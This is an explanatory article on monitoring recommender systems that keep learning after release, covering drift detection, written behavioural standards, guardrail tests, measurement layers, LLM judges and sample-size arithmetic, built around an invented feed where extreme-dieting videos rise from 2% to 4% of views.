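# Monitoring recommender systems that keep learning after release: detecting behavioural drift and deciding who corrects it

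## How a recommender keeps changing after release

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Social networks, news aggregators, music services, online shops and advertising networks all run them (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, 2022). Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, and two people who open the same app at the same moment see different items.

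Many recommender systems are learning recommenders, meaning that the company keeps updating the model from users' behaviour after release. The recommendations can therefore change without anyone at the company deciding that they should. Monitoring means noticing such changes, judging whether they matter and getting someone to correct those that do.

The running example is an invented short-video feed with 1 billion views a day. The exposure share of a kind of content is the share of all views it gets. On this feed, the exposure share of videos that promote extreme dieting doubles from 2% to 4%, or from 20 million views a day to 40 million. The share for everything else falls only from 98% to 96%, and a chart of total viewing could easily hide the change. Dieting videos are a hard case even before their share changes. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that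 someone has an eating disorder, and if research links dieting videos to bad outcomes for that person, but the person still wants to watch them.

### From billions of items to one screen

Running a large model over billions of videos each time a user opens an app would be too expensive for any company, so engineers build the recommender in stages. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), the first stage is moderation, in which the platform removes items that break its rules. Only the remaining items can be recommended.

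The system then gathers candidates. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's course material on recommendation. X's For You feed draws on two sources, according to the notes to its published code (X, 2026): recent posts from accounts the user follows and, from all other accounts, posts whose embeddings lie close to the user's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, and training places users near the items they tend to respond to. X also drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked authors.

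Next a model predicts how this user would react to each remaining candidate. X's model produces a probability for each of 15 actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. A formula turns these predictions into one score:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of an action and wᵢ is the weight the company gives it. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.

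A small change in a weight can reorder the feed. Suppose the invented service gives a finished video a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 10. A cooking clip with a 60% chance of being finished and a 1% chance of being shared scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. An extreme-dieting clip with chances of 45% and 2% scores 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 and ranks below it. If someone raises the weight of a share to 20, the cooking clip scores 0.80 and the dieting clip 0.85, so their order flips even though the videos, the user and the predictions are the same. Real weights can be lopsided, too. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports a reading of the formula Twitter published in 2023 in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75.

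After scoring items, a recommender applies corrections. Demotion lowers an item's rank so that fewer people see it, without removing it. Filters remove items, and diversity rules stop one author or theme from filling the screen. On Instagram's Explore page, such rules can filter or demote potentially harmful items and break up runs of posts by the same author, according to *Instagram Explore*, ifding's notes on Meta's *Scaling the Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023). X lowers the scores of repeated authors before it picks the top posts, then runs a final filter for spam, violence and deleted material.

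Some recommenders no longer have all these stages. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) replaced most of them with a single model in a test on the streaming service Yandex Music. The old system used more than 15 candidate generators to produce roughly 10,000 tracks per request, one model to cut these to 3,000, and another to rank them. The new model generated and ranked at most 1,200 tracks, but fixed weights still combined its separate predictions into the final score.

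Different teams usually own these parts, though the split varies by company. Machine-learning engineers build the models that gather candidates and predict reactions. Product managers tend to set the weights with those engineers, since the weights reflect what the company wants more of. An integrity or trust-and-safety team writes the policies for removals and demotions and builds the classifiers that apply them, while a data team runs the logs that the other teams depend on. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that in mature systems a product's candidate, pre-ranking and ranking models commonly train on one shared dataset.

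Ownership can be divided even more finely. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, each with its own product goals, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023), which describes monitoring at the advertising company Outbrain, points out that separate teams can add input signals without knowing how they relate to other teams' signals. Nobody then automatically owns the share of exposure that goes to dieting videos, because all the parts of the system produce it together.

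### Learning from logged behaviour

When a user opens the feed, the system stores the inputs the model used for that request. The user's reactions arrive seconds, hours or days later, and a joining program attaches them to the stored record to make a training example. Guo and colleagues stress the timing because, if the stored inputs include anything that happened after the request, the model trains on information it will never have in live use and its test scores come out too high.

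A recommender also learns from missing clicks. Users rarely say that they dislike something, so engineers treat a missing click as a rejection once a set time has passed, as Huyen (2022) explains in notes for a Stanford course on machine-learning systems. A short wait produces new examples quickly but mislabels later clicks as rejections. Huyen cites a study by Twitter's advertising team in which most clicks on ads came within five minutes and some came hours later.

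Companies differ in how often they train on these examples. In periodic retraining, engineers collect a batch of examples, train a new version of the model, check it and replace the old version. In online training, the model keeps training while it serves users, and the system copies the updated parameters to the live servers at short intervals.

The standard historical account of online training is *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system built at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and used in a commercial product called BytePlus Recommend. Its models are several terabytes in size, too large to copy in full every few minutes. The engineers therefore copied only the recently changed embeddings to the live model every few minutes, and updated the network's shared weights once a day, when traffic was lowest. As a result, the live model always combined parts of different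 ages, but Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss of quality from this.

They also measured how much more frequent updates improved predictions. On a public dataset covering seven days of advertising clicks, they trained a model on the first five days and then fed it the last two in sequence, refreshing the serving copy at different intervals. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour, against about 79.4% for a model without online training, so hourly updates gave most of the benefit. A seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models showed much larger daily improvements, of 14% to 18%. Both experiments measured how well the model predicted clicks, not whether the mix of things people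 saw had changed.

Several large services now update their recommenders at intervals of minutes. The Yandex model receives an update every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes to prepare, so the live version has typically trained on events less than an hour old. *TAGR* (2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, continually trains its live-stream advertising recommender and periodically copies the new parameters to its servers, for more than 400 million daily users. In a ByteDance production system, training altered more than 10% of the embedding parameters within ten minutes, according to *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers withheld updates, accuracy fell quickly, and it recovered as soon as an update arrived.

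Services still retrain periodically, partly because training costs money and partly because a fixed schedule is predictable. *When to Retrain* (2026) found that when a refresh takes a long time, retraining on a schedule is more robust than retraining whenever an alarm goes off. Many services combine periodic retraining with continuous updates. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a slower model, trained daily on that day's interactions, whose suggestions enter the ranking stage together with those of a real-time model.

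Anyone who later investigates a recommender is therefore examining a collection of models that update on different schedules. ByteDance's engineers saved a full snapshot of Monolith's training servers only once a day, so a snapshot alone would not show what was live at a particular time, such as 3 p.m.

### What can change the behaviour

The doubling of extreme-dieting videos on the invented feed could have any of the following origins, or several at once.

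- An edited weight. Companies adjust weights often. Twitter stored its weights apart from its code for that reason, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and the published file had already changed once by the time he wrote.
- A code fault. A bug might switch off the demotion of dieting videos that lack captions. Huyen warns that much of what looks like a change in the outside world on a monitoring dashboard comes from internal errors, such as wrongly filled gaps in the data or the wrong version of a model. Two Google engineers who reviewed 96 breakdowns of a large machine-learning pipeline traced 60 of them to causes not directly related to machine learning.
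- A model refresh. A new version can predict different reactions from the same inputs. When Yandex switched test users to its single model, "repeat" commands rose by 15.25%, so those listeners were evidently getting a different selection.
- New content. One dieting video spreads widely, and creators upload thousands of imitations.
- New users. The service launches in another country, or a celebrity mentions it. The average can move although no existing user's feed has changed.
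- Changed tastes. Interest in dieting might rise every January and fall again by March.
- The system's influence on its own training data. In this feedback loop, recommendations shape what people watch, and what they watch becomes the next training data, so a small early lead for dieting videos can grow.

A company that keeps proper records can look up an edited weight, a software change or a new model version. Those records don't show new users arriving or tastes shifting, because no employee made those changes. Online training falls between these cases, because the company sets the update schedule but nobody decides what each update will contain.

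### Data drift and behavioural drift

Engineers use "drift" for two things that need separate alarms. Data drift is a change in the data the model receives, which may or may not change what it recommends. Behavioural drift occurs when what the recommender shows moves away from its intended behaviour over time, whatever the cause. Intended behaviour means the written standard people use to judge what the system does.

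Data drift can occur without behavioural drift. Suppose school holidays begin and many users of the invented feed move their viewing from the evening to the morning. The hour of day is one of the model's inputs, so that input shifts sharply. The exposure share of extreme-dieting videos stays at 2%, and the rest of the feed also still meets its standard.

The edited weight in the cooking-and-dieting example is the opposite case. On the day someone raises the weight given to sharing a video, the people using the app, the videos available and the kinds of input the model receives all stay the same, but the exposure share of extreme-dieting videos rises. If the company's standard rules out such a rise, this is behavioural drift without data drift. In a recommender that keeps learning, the inputs soon change too, because the new viewing habits enter the logs.

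Outbrain's Drifter tracks the inputs to the company's models, including how many distinct values a signal takes and how often it is present, and sends an alert when these change. Such a tool would detect the holiday shift, but it would miss the edited weight at the moment the edit took effect. Detecting the edit then requires counting what users were shown.

### Checks before release and monitoring afterwards

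Before release, engineers can test a new model on logged data. They can also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users receive the old and the new version during the same period. Yandex did both. Lipkina and colleagues report that one of their offline measures used only tracks the old system had already played to people, so it could not show how well the new model ordered tracks that only it would suggest. They relied chiefly on the A/B test, which had 8% of eligible users in each group. In that test, the new model raised the number of active listeners by 1.41%. They write that the test establishes short-term viability, but not long-term effects or effects on the full population. They did not measure the diversity of artists or how far listening concentrated on a few items.

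Some effects appear only after a recommender is released to all users. In a test on 8% of users, creators still earn most of their views through the old system, so they have little reason to change what they make. A full release gives them a reason. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* lists creators, users and the platform's own designers among those who adapt to a platform's effects. Huyen observes that feedback loops are also hard to find before release, because the system has no users yet to give it feedback.

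The simplest reason to monitor a recommender after release is that the live model soon differs from the one that was tested. A model updated every ten minutes changes 144 times a day. Companies check updates automatically, but no person can review how each one affects what people see. A 2025 talk at the engineering conference @Scale describes a network that carries updates for 20,000 models, with steps that include storage, integrity validation and safe rollout. According to another @Scale talk, Instagram had about ten models running on graphics processors at the beginning of 2023, and released and monitored them manually. Manual release and monitoring are not practical for a thousand models.

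Suppose a new model for the invented feed passed a two-week A/B test in which extreme-dieting videos made up 2% of views in both groups. The test was sound, but it covered only one version of the model, for two weeks, with part of the audience. The share rose to 4% later. To detect that rise, someone has to keep measuring what the current version shows to everybody. To call it a fault, they need a standard that the company wrote down beforehand.

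## Writing down what the system is meant to do

A company can define what its feed is meant to do in at least four ways: by the objective it trains the model on, by the behaviour of the last release it approved, by what users say they want, or by a limit on some outcome. On the invented feed, the rise in extreme-dieting videos from 2% to 4% of views can be acceptable under one of these standards but not another. If the company hasn't chosen a standard in advance, it will have to argue about which to use while the videos keep spreading.

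### The objective and the last approved release

The training objective is the quantity that engineers build the ranking to increase. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a December 2021 press report that TikTok's ranking predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. Such measures stand in for a broad aim, like keeping users entertained. Companies use them because, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, the broad aim doesn't help them choose one item for one person at one moment.

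Suppose average watch time on the invented feed rose from 50 to 52 minutes a day while the dieting share doubled. If the objective is watch time, this counts as an improvement. Engineers who monitor only watch time will miss any fault that keeps people watching, though they will notice one that bores people. Companies also change their objectives, as Facebook did in 2018 when it began to favour posts likely to start conversations.

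Another standard is the last approved release. If dieting videos had a 2% share when the company approved the current version, 4% is a departure, regardless of what happened to watch time. This standard is easy to adopt because nobody has to agree on what an ideal feed looks like. But it treats whatever the approved version did as correct, so a 2% share would pass even if it was already too high. And when a model updates every ten minutes, the company has to record which version it approved and what people saw at the time, or it will have nothing to compare with.

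### What users say they want

People often click on things they would not ask for. Milli and colleagues measured this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets in shuffled order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

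Across all tweets, people rated Twitter's selection slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). For political tweets, they rated Twitter's selection lower, by 0.18. They also judged the tweets Twitter selected to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter had found in its own experiments that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore met its objective while selecting political tweets that people wanted less than those in the chronological selection.

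The differences in what people wanted were small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues also compared the feeds at only one point in time, so they could not see how a ranking changes what people post.

They then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and partisan, but mainly because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. A company that made stated wishes its only standard might show people more of what they already believe.

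Later research has mostly found the same gap between engagement and what people say they value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in posts, using feeds collected in September and October 2024. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated on average at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the Republican figure was slightly positive.

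Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause, because people sometimes reply to posts they object to and X gives predicted replies a heavy weight. They have less evidence for this, only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Personal values are also an imperfect guide to what someone wants from a feed, since a person who values tradition may open the app for football.

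Asking people directly what they want has its own difficulties. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans under 25 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The study excluded four people who showed no such gap, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the gap is. Its discussion of the limits of surveys is more useful. A platform cannot ask about every item, and an answer about one post is hard to apply to others. Feed controls don't fully solve these problems, because users often struggle to use them.

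How a platform asks users what they want may matter a good deal. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When a second group described their wishes using a structured manual method, 33% preferred the result and 28% the baseline, which was not a clear improvement.

To apply this standard to the invented feed, the company would have to survey viewers of dieting videos. If most say they want fewer of these videos, the rise is a fault. If most want more, the rise is acceptable under this standard, including for viewers with eating disorders, the case that troubled Stray and colleagues.

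### Limits and guardrails

A limit on an outcome avoids that problem because it applies whatever people click on or ask for. If the company has decided that extreme-dieting videos may make up at most 2.5% of views, then 4% exceeds the limit by 15 million views a day, and the company can call that a breach before it knows the cause. But the company will struggle to explain why 2.5% is acceptable and 3% is not, and the share of views is only a stand-in for the harm that the limit is supposed to prevent.

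Many companies already use limits when they decide whether to release a change. A guardrail is a numeric limit that a change may not breach, whatever it gains elsewhere. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify applies them. In an A/B test, a change passes only if it meets four conditions:

- at least one measure that the team hoped to improve has improved;
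- every guardrail measure has stayed within its margin;
- no measure has become significantly worse;
- the test itself was sound, for instance in how it divided users between the groups.

A team trying to increase music listening might use podcast listening as a guardrail metric, to check that the change doesn't just move people from podcasts to music.

A change passes the guardrail test only if there is good evidence that it doesn't do too much harm. Let δ be the true difference between the new version and the old one, where positive is better, and let m be the largest loss the company will accept. Analysts start by assuming that δ ≤ −m, and pass the change only if the data give good reason to reject that assumption. On the invented feed, where a higher dieting share is worse, they would have to rule out a rise of m or more in that share.

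This strictness can block harmless changes. Suppose a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To raise the overall chance to 80%, Schultzberg and colleagues would design each test, including the one for improvement, to succeed about 98% of the time. That takes more users or longer tests, so a team in a hurry has a reason to ask for fewer guardrails or wider margins.

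A larger weakness is that analysts compare each release only with the version before it. Suppose the invented service lets each release raise the dieting share by up to 5% of its current level, and every release uses the whole allowance. After n releases the share is

2% × 1.05ⁿ

After ten releases the share is 3.26%, an increase of 63%. After fourteen, which takes about six months with a release every two weeks, it is 3.96%, roughly double its starting value. Every release has stayed within its allowance.

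Spotify's third condition is a partial defence. In a large enough test, analysts would detect a 5% worsening and stop the release even though it fell within the margin. Smaller rises are harder to detect, and 70 undetected rises of 1% each would also double the share. A release test also doesn't cover what the model learns between releases.

### Fixed, moving and renewed references

Drug researchers call this kind of slow decline bio-creep. It can occur when they test each new drug only against the last one found acceptable. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software whose maker keeps submitting updates. They tracked the share of ill people the software correctly identified and the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, with a margin of 5 percentage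 points on each. Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended well below their starting values. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version limited the decline.

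Comparing every update with the original version can also go wrong. In a second simulation, the updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better. This comparison performed worst, because software that had improved a great deal could lose much of the gain and still look acceptable beside the original. Comparison with the latest version gave the best average performance. One policy that Feng and colleagues propose adds a benchmark that changes only when a new version proves better than the old benchmark.

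The invented feed could face the same choice. The table assumes a 5% margin and releases that each add 5% to the dieting share.

| Reference | What the company compares with | Result over ten releases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The 2% share at launch | The second release fails, at 2.2% | Later improvements can disappear without an alarm |
| Moving | The version now live | All ten pass, and the share reaches 3.26% | Small losses compound |
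| Periodically renewed | A share that reviewers set on fixed dates | The second release after each review fails | Reviewers may accept drift as normal |

Renewal works only if the reviewers make a real decision. If they copy the current share into the specification every three months, a 5% rise per quarter compounds to about 22% in a year. They should keep the original reference on the chart and write down why any new reference is better.

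The company should sometimes change the reference share. If it widens its definition of extreme dieting and the measured share rises from 2% to 3% overnight, users are still seeing the same videos, and the company should recalculate the reference under the new definition. If a successful demotion cuts the share to 1%, the company should lower the reference too, or the share could return to 2% without anyone noticing. A seasonal rise in cooking videos before a holiday may justify a seasonal reference. A January rise in extreme dieting videos is a weaker reason for one, because greater demand does not make the videos safer.

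The medical simulations are only a partial guide here. Feng and colleagues assumed a stable group of patients, and they advise against using their stricter policies when the relative merits of different versions keep changing. A feed's audience changes all the time. A diagnosis also has a correct answer, whereas somebody has to decide how much of a feed should go to dieting videos.

### Who should write it

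The company's own staff usually decide what a recommender system is meant to do. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which designers set the goals, choose the tests and judge the results, while users take part mainly as research subjects or through their clicks.

The product team is well placed to write down what the system is meant to do. It knows what the system can measure and what would be lost by setting a limit, and it can change the ranking. But it would be setting the standard for its own work, and in a business that depends on advertising, it has a reason to prefer a standard it can meet by increasing watch time.

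A policy team is less tied to those targets and has experience defining harmful content. But it may write rules that nobody can measure, or set a limit so low that the feed hides videos about recovery from eating disorders. If the policy team has no authority over releases, the product team can ignore it.

Users can report things that their behaviour doesn't reveal. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to build a feed for an imagined person, they weighed accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance, much as a designer would have to. A vote among all users is less suitable for the dieting limit, because most users are not at risk and could outvote those who are.

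Affected communities include people with eating disorders, their families, and creators who would lose views under a stricter limit. They may recognise harms or unfair demotions that staff would miss. Involving them is hard in practice because the company has to decide who speaks for each group, the groups will disagree, and the process takes time. The company can also consult them and then do as it likes, so Ekstrand and colleagues want these groups to be full co-designers. Their proposal draws on Scandinavian projects in which trade unions gained influence over workplace technology, though they concede that recommender research has few working examples of bringing a wide range of people's values into design.

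The policy team is the best choice to write a limit on harm. The product team should check that the measure works, and users and affected groups should see the draft and receive a written answer to their objections. The product team should not be able to loosen the limit alone.

### A specification for the invented feed

A usable standard can fit on one page. Everything in this one is invented, including the numbers.

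| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The feed does not increase the exposure share of videos that promote extreme dieting, even if watch time rises. Videos about recovery, medical advice and news reports do not count. |
| Measure | Share of all views each day, averaged over seven days, under version 1 of the written definition |
| Limit | At most 2.5% of views. In addition, no release may raise the share by 5% or more compared with the version it replaces. |
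| Reference | 2.0%, the average for September 2026. It stays fixed until the review. |
| Owner | The head of the policy team, who can stop a release. The product team supplies the figures. |
| Review date | 1 April 2027, or earlier if the definition changes or the service opens in a new country |

The 5% rule stops a single bad release, while the 2.5% ceiling catches a series of smaller increases. If each release raises the share by just under 5%, the share passes 2.5% at the fifth release, about ten weeks in. By then the feed is showing 5 million more dieting videos a day than in September. The ceiling also applies to changes that the model learns between releases.

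Most later arguments will probably be about what "promote" means. A video of someone describing a week without food could be a warning, a boast or both, and the measured share depends on how the company classifies such videos.

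## Choosing what to measure

The specification for the invented feed relies on one number, the exposure share of extreme-dieting videos. That is the right number for judging whether the feed has breached the specification, but it can take days to estimate, is little help in finding the cause, and doesn't measure whether viewers are worse off. Engineers can measure a recommender at four layers: the inputs the model receives, the predictions it makes, the items people see, and what happens to those people afterwards.

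Huyen lists raw inputs, processed inputs, predictions and accuracy as the things to monitor in any machine-learning system. In a recommender, the scoring formula, demotions and filters act after the prediction, so engineers also have to measure what users are shown.

| Layer | Typical measures | Delay | Main cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How often a signal is present, how many values it takes, its range | Seconds to minutes | Computing, for hundreds of signals per model | Anything that changes later in the system, such as an edited weight |
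| Predictions | Average predicted chance of each action, gap between predicted and actual rates | Minutes, or longer if reactions are slow | Low | Harmful items that the model correctly predicts people will watch |
| What people see | Exposure share, variety of creators, share of unpersonalised responses | Minutes for logged facts, days for human labels | Labelling | Whether people wanted the items or suffered from them |
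| What happens to users | Watch time, hidden videos, complaints, survey answers | Seconds for clicks, weeks or months for surveys | Designing surveys and getting answers | The cause, and people who have already left |

### Inputs and predictions

Outbrain's Drifter is a good example of input monitoring because it needs little computing power and its makers describe a fault it helped to find. It tracks how often each signal is present and how many distinct values the signal has, and it estimates how much the signal helps to predict an outcome such as a click. One copy of the program needs two processor threads and less than a gigabyte of memory, partly because it estimates the number of distinct values instead of counting them exactly. Engineers compare each figure with an earlier one and set a threshold for the difference. Škrlj and colleagues found that these simple differences were usually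 enough to understand a problem.

In an example from Škrlj and colleagues, a signal that several teams had worked to introduce went missing for a time. The share of records containing it fell, and so did its estimated usefulness. When the values returned, the usefulness score recovered but varied more than before, which suggested that the process producing the signal had also changed. The model's quality fell too, but the drop became visible slightly later and would not have shown engineers which of hundreds of signals to examine. Škrlj and colleagues don't report how many faults Drifter misses or how many false alerts it sends, so this one success is not enough to judge its reliability.

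On the invented feed, a tool like this could detect within minutes that captions had disappeared from a third of videos. If the feed relies on captions to demote dieting videos, engineers could repair the fault before the weekly exposure share changed much. But most shifts in inputs are harmless, as Huyen points out, and staff who get an alert for every shift soon stop reading the alerts. Input measures are therefore more useful for tracing a fault than for deciding whether the feed is behaving as intended.

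Predictions are easier to monitor because each is a single number. Huyen gives the example of a model that answers "no" to everything for ten minutes. Engineers can spot this immediately, even if the true answers arrive days later. They can also compare predictions with results. If a video recommender gives a group of videos a 45% chance of being finished and people finish 45% of them, its predictions for that group are accurate on average. But it could still fill the feed with extreme-dieting videos because it correctly predicted that people would watch them.

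Engineers sometimes treat a change in predictions as evidence that the inputs have changed, which Huyen notes assumes a fixed model. If a feed's model updates every ten minutes, its predictions can also shift because the model has learned something new. To tell the two causes apart, engineers would need to run the same test inputs through the old and new versions of the model.

### Normal answers without personalisation

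A recommender can fail while appearing to work. If the database of viewing histories stops responding, for example, the service may show the day's most popular videos instead of personalised recommendations. The app still gets a quick response with no error, so the usual charts of speed and failed requests look normal. Engineers call this substitute a fallback, and a team may not notice it unless they count how often it is used.

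*Measuring operational quality of recommendations* (2018), the abstract of a talk about the fashion retailer Zalando, recommends recording such a response as unsuccessful. The team could then agree on a target with the people who use the service, for example that 85% of order-confirmation emails contain recommendations based on the purchase. The abstract also describes a subtler cause of the same kind of failure, an app that starts converting a case-sensitive identifier to lower case. It gives no figures on how often these failures happened at Zalando.

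Silent fallback could even explain the whole rise on the invented feed. Assume that 2% of personalised recommendations promote extreme dieting but that 12% of the popular list does, because a few dieting videos have spread widely. If fallback goes from almost no views to 20% of them, the overall share becomes

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%

The model's predictions could be normal for everyone who still gets them, even while other users get responses that aren't personalised. To detect this, the service has to record how it chose the items in each response. This adds very little overhead, but it won't identify responses that are personalised and still bad.

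### Large language models as judges

A company can count fallbacks from its logs alone, but a person or a model has to review a video to decide whether it promotes extreme dieting. The company can give part of this work to an LLM judge, a large language model that scores recommendations against written criteria. The judge can make mistakes, so people have to check its scores.

Netflix tested such a check on recommendation explanations, the short messages that tell a viewer, for example, that a holiday romance resembles one they have watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes the message and LLM judges pass or reject it on three essential criteria. If a judge rejects a message, the writing model receives the judge's stated reason and tries again. After three failed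 retries, the system drops the message. During a five-week test involving tens of millions of members, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of messages a week and passed more than 75%.

Each week people checked about 300 messages. The sample covered those that passed immediately, those that passed after revision and those the system dropped, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people labelled each message, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers then scored the judge and every human rater against those labels, and required that

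judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters correctly reject 95%, 94% and 93% of the bad messages. Their average is 94% with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the judge must reach 92%, two standard deviations below the average. In a week with harder messages, they might score 96%, 92% and 82%, and the judge would need only about 76%. Kong and colleagues wanted this flexibility so that the judge would not be penalised for cases that people also find difficult. But with only three raters, one careless person can greatly reduce the required score.

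The judge stayed above the threshold on every measure throughout the test. This is encouraging, but it also means that the alert and the repair that should follow have never been needed on the live service. The weekly reading was more informative, because people found messages comparing stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but had very different cultural contexts, and others that met every essential criterion but were still confusing. Agreement scores can miss such faults because a judge and a rater who follow the same incomplete criteria will both pass the message. Netflix's writing experts revise the criteria when a pattern recurs.

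Running the whole system cost a few thousand dollars a week in computing, excluding the raters' time. Kong and colleagues ran it for months rather than years, and they keep the criteria confidential. Their judges assess only the message, so they could find an explanation flawless even if the service should never have recommended the title. The weekly human check would carry over to the invented feed, but the judge there would have to apply the written definition of extreme dieting to the videos themselves.

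### How many views to label

Whether people or a judge do the labelling, the company needs enough labelled views to distinguish a real rise from chance. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size (the power). If p₁ is the share in one period and p₂ the share in the next, the number of views to label in each period is approximately

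n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

For a rise from 2% to 2.2%, the formula gives a sample of about 80,600, roughly seventy times the sample needed for a rise from 2% to 4%. The change is a tenth of the size, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, that alone would make the sample a hundred times larger. The increase is smaller because a share of 2.2% varies less from sample to sample than a share of 4%.

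If a rater needs 30 seconds per video, 1,140 labels take about nine and a half hours and 80,600 take about 670. Under the invented specification, which is stricter still, no release may raise the share by 5%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% takes about 315,000 labelled views for each version, which is too many for human raters. A weekly sample the size of Netflix's would be far too small to detect even the doubling reliably. With 300 views in each period, the company would have about a 30% chance of detecting it.

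These figures assume that the views are independent and randomly sampled. If a thousand views come from a few heavy users, or from one evening when a single clip was popular, they contain much less information. The company can reduce the work by labelling each video once and applying that label to all of its views. One label on a popular clip might then cover a million views, but a wrong label would affect all of them.

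An automated classifier could label everything and remove the sampling problem, but its errors don't average out. Suppose it recognises 80% of extreme-dieting videos and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. When the true share is 2%, the measured share is

0.8 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.58%

The feed would appear to breach its 2.5% limit on the first day. When the true share doubles to 4%, the measured share rises only to 4.16%, an increase of about 60%. If human checks supply the two error rates, engineers can work back to the true share:

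true share = (measured share − 1%) / (80% − 1%)

Those rates can change when creators adopt new slang for fasting, so the company has to keep checking them, as Netflix does with its judges.

### What an average can hide

A correct measurement of 4% still leaves open who is seeing the videos. Suppose the invented feed has 10 million users, each watching 100 videos a day. The share could have risen to 4% for all of them. Or 95% of users could be exactly where they were, at 2%, while the other 5% are at 42%:

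0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 42% = 4%

| | Everyone rises to 4% | 5% of users rise to 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall exposure share | 4% | 4% |
| Dieting videos a day for the median user | 4 | 2 |
| Dieting videos a day for the most exposed 5% | 4 | 42 |
| Users with more than 20% dieting videos | None | 500,000 |
| Dieting videos expected in a random 1,140 views | About 46 | About 46 |

The random sample comes out the same in both cases because nearly every view in it belongs to a different person. To tell the cases apart, the company has to label enough of each person's views to calculate a share for every user, then look at how those shares are distributed. The share at the 99th percentile and the number of users above a fixed level, such as 20%, are better measures than the median. In the concentrated case, the share at the 99th percentile rises from about 2% to 42%, while the median stays at 2%.

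One day is too short for this, because someone who watches ten videos and happens to see two about dieting has a share of 20%. A user who watches 100 videos a day sees 700 in a week. If the true share is 2%, about 7 to 21 of those would normally be about dieting, so a share of 20% would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The company could leave out people with too few views, but it would then have to monitor new users separately. It should also restrict access to the individual figures, because a list of people who watch almost only extreme dieting videos is close to a list of people who may have an eating disorder.

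Slicing, or calculating the share separately for each age group, language and country, can reveal a problem that is lost in the total. If one language accounts for 1% of views and its dieting share rises from 2% to 12%, the overall share rises only to 2.1%. Detecting that overall change takes about 315,000 labelled views per period. Within that language, about 100 labelled views per period would be enough to detect the rise.

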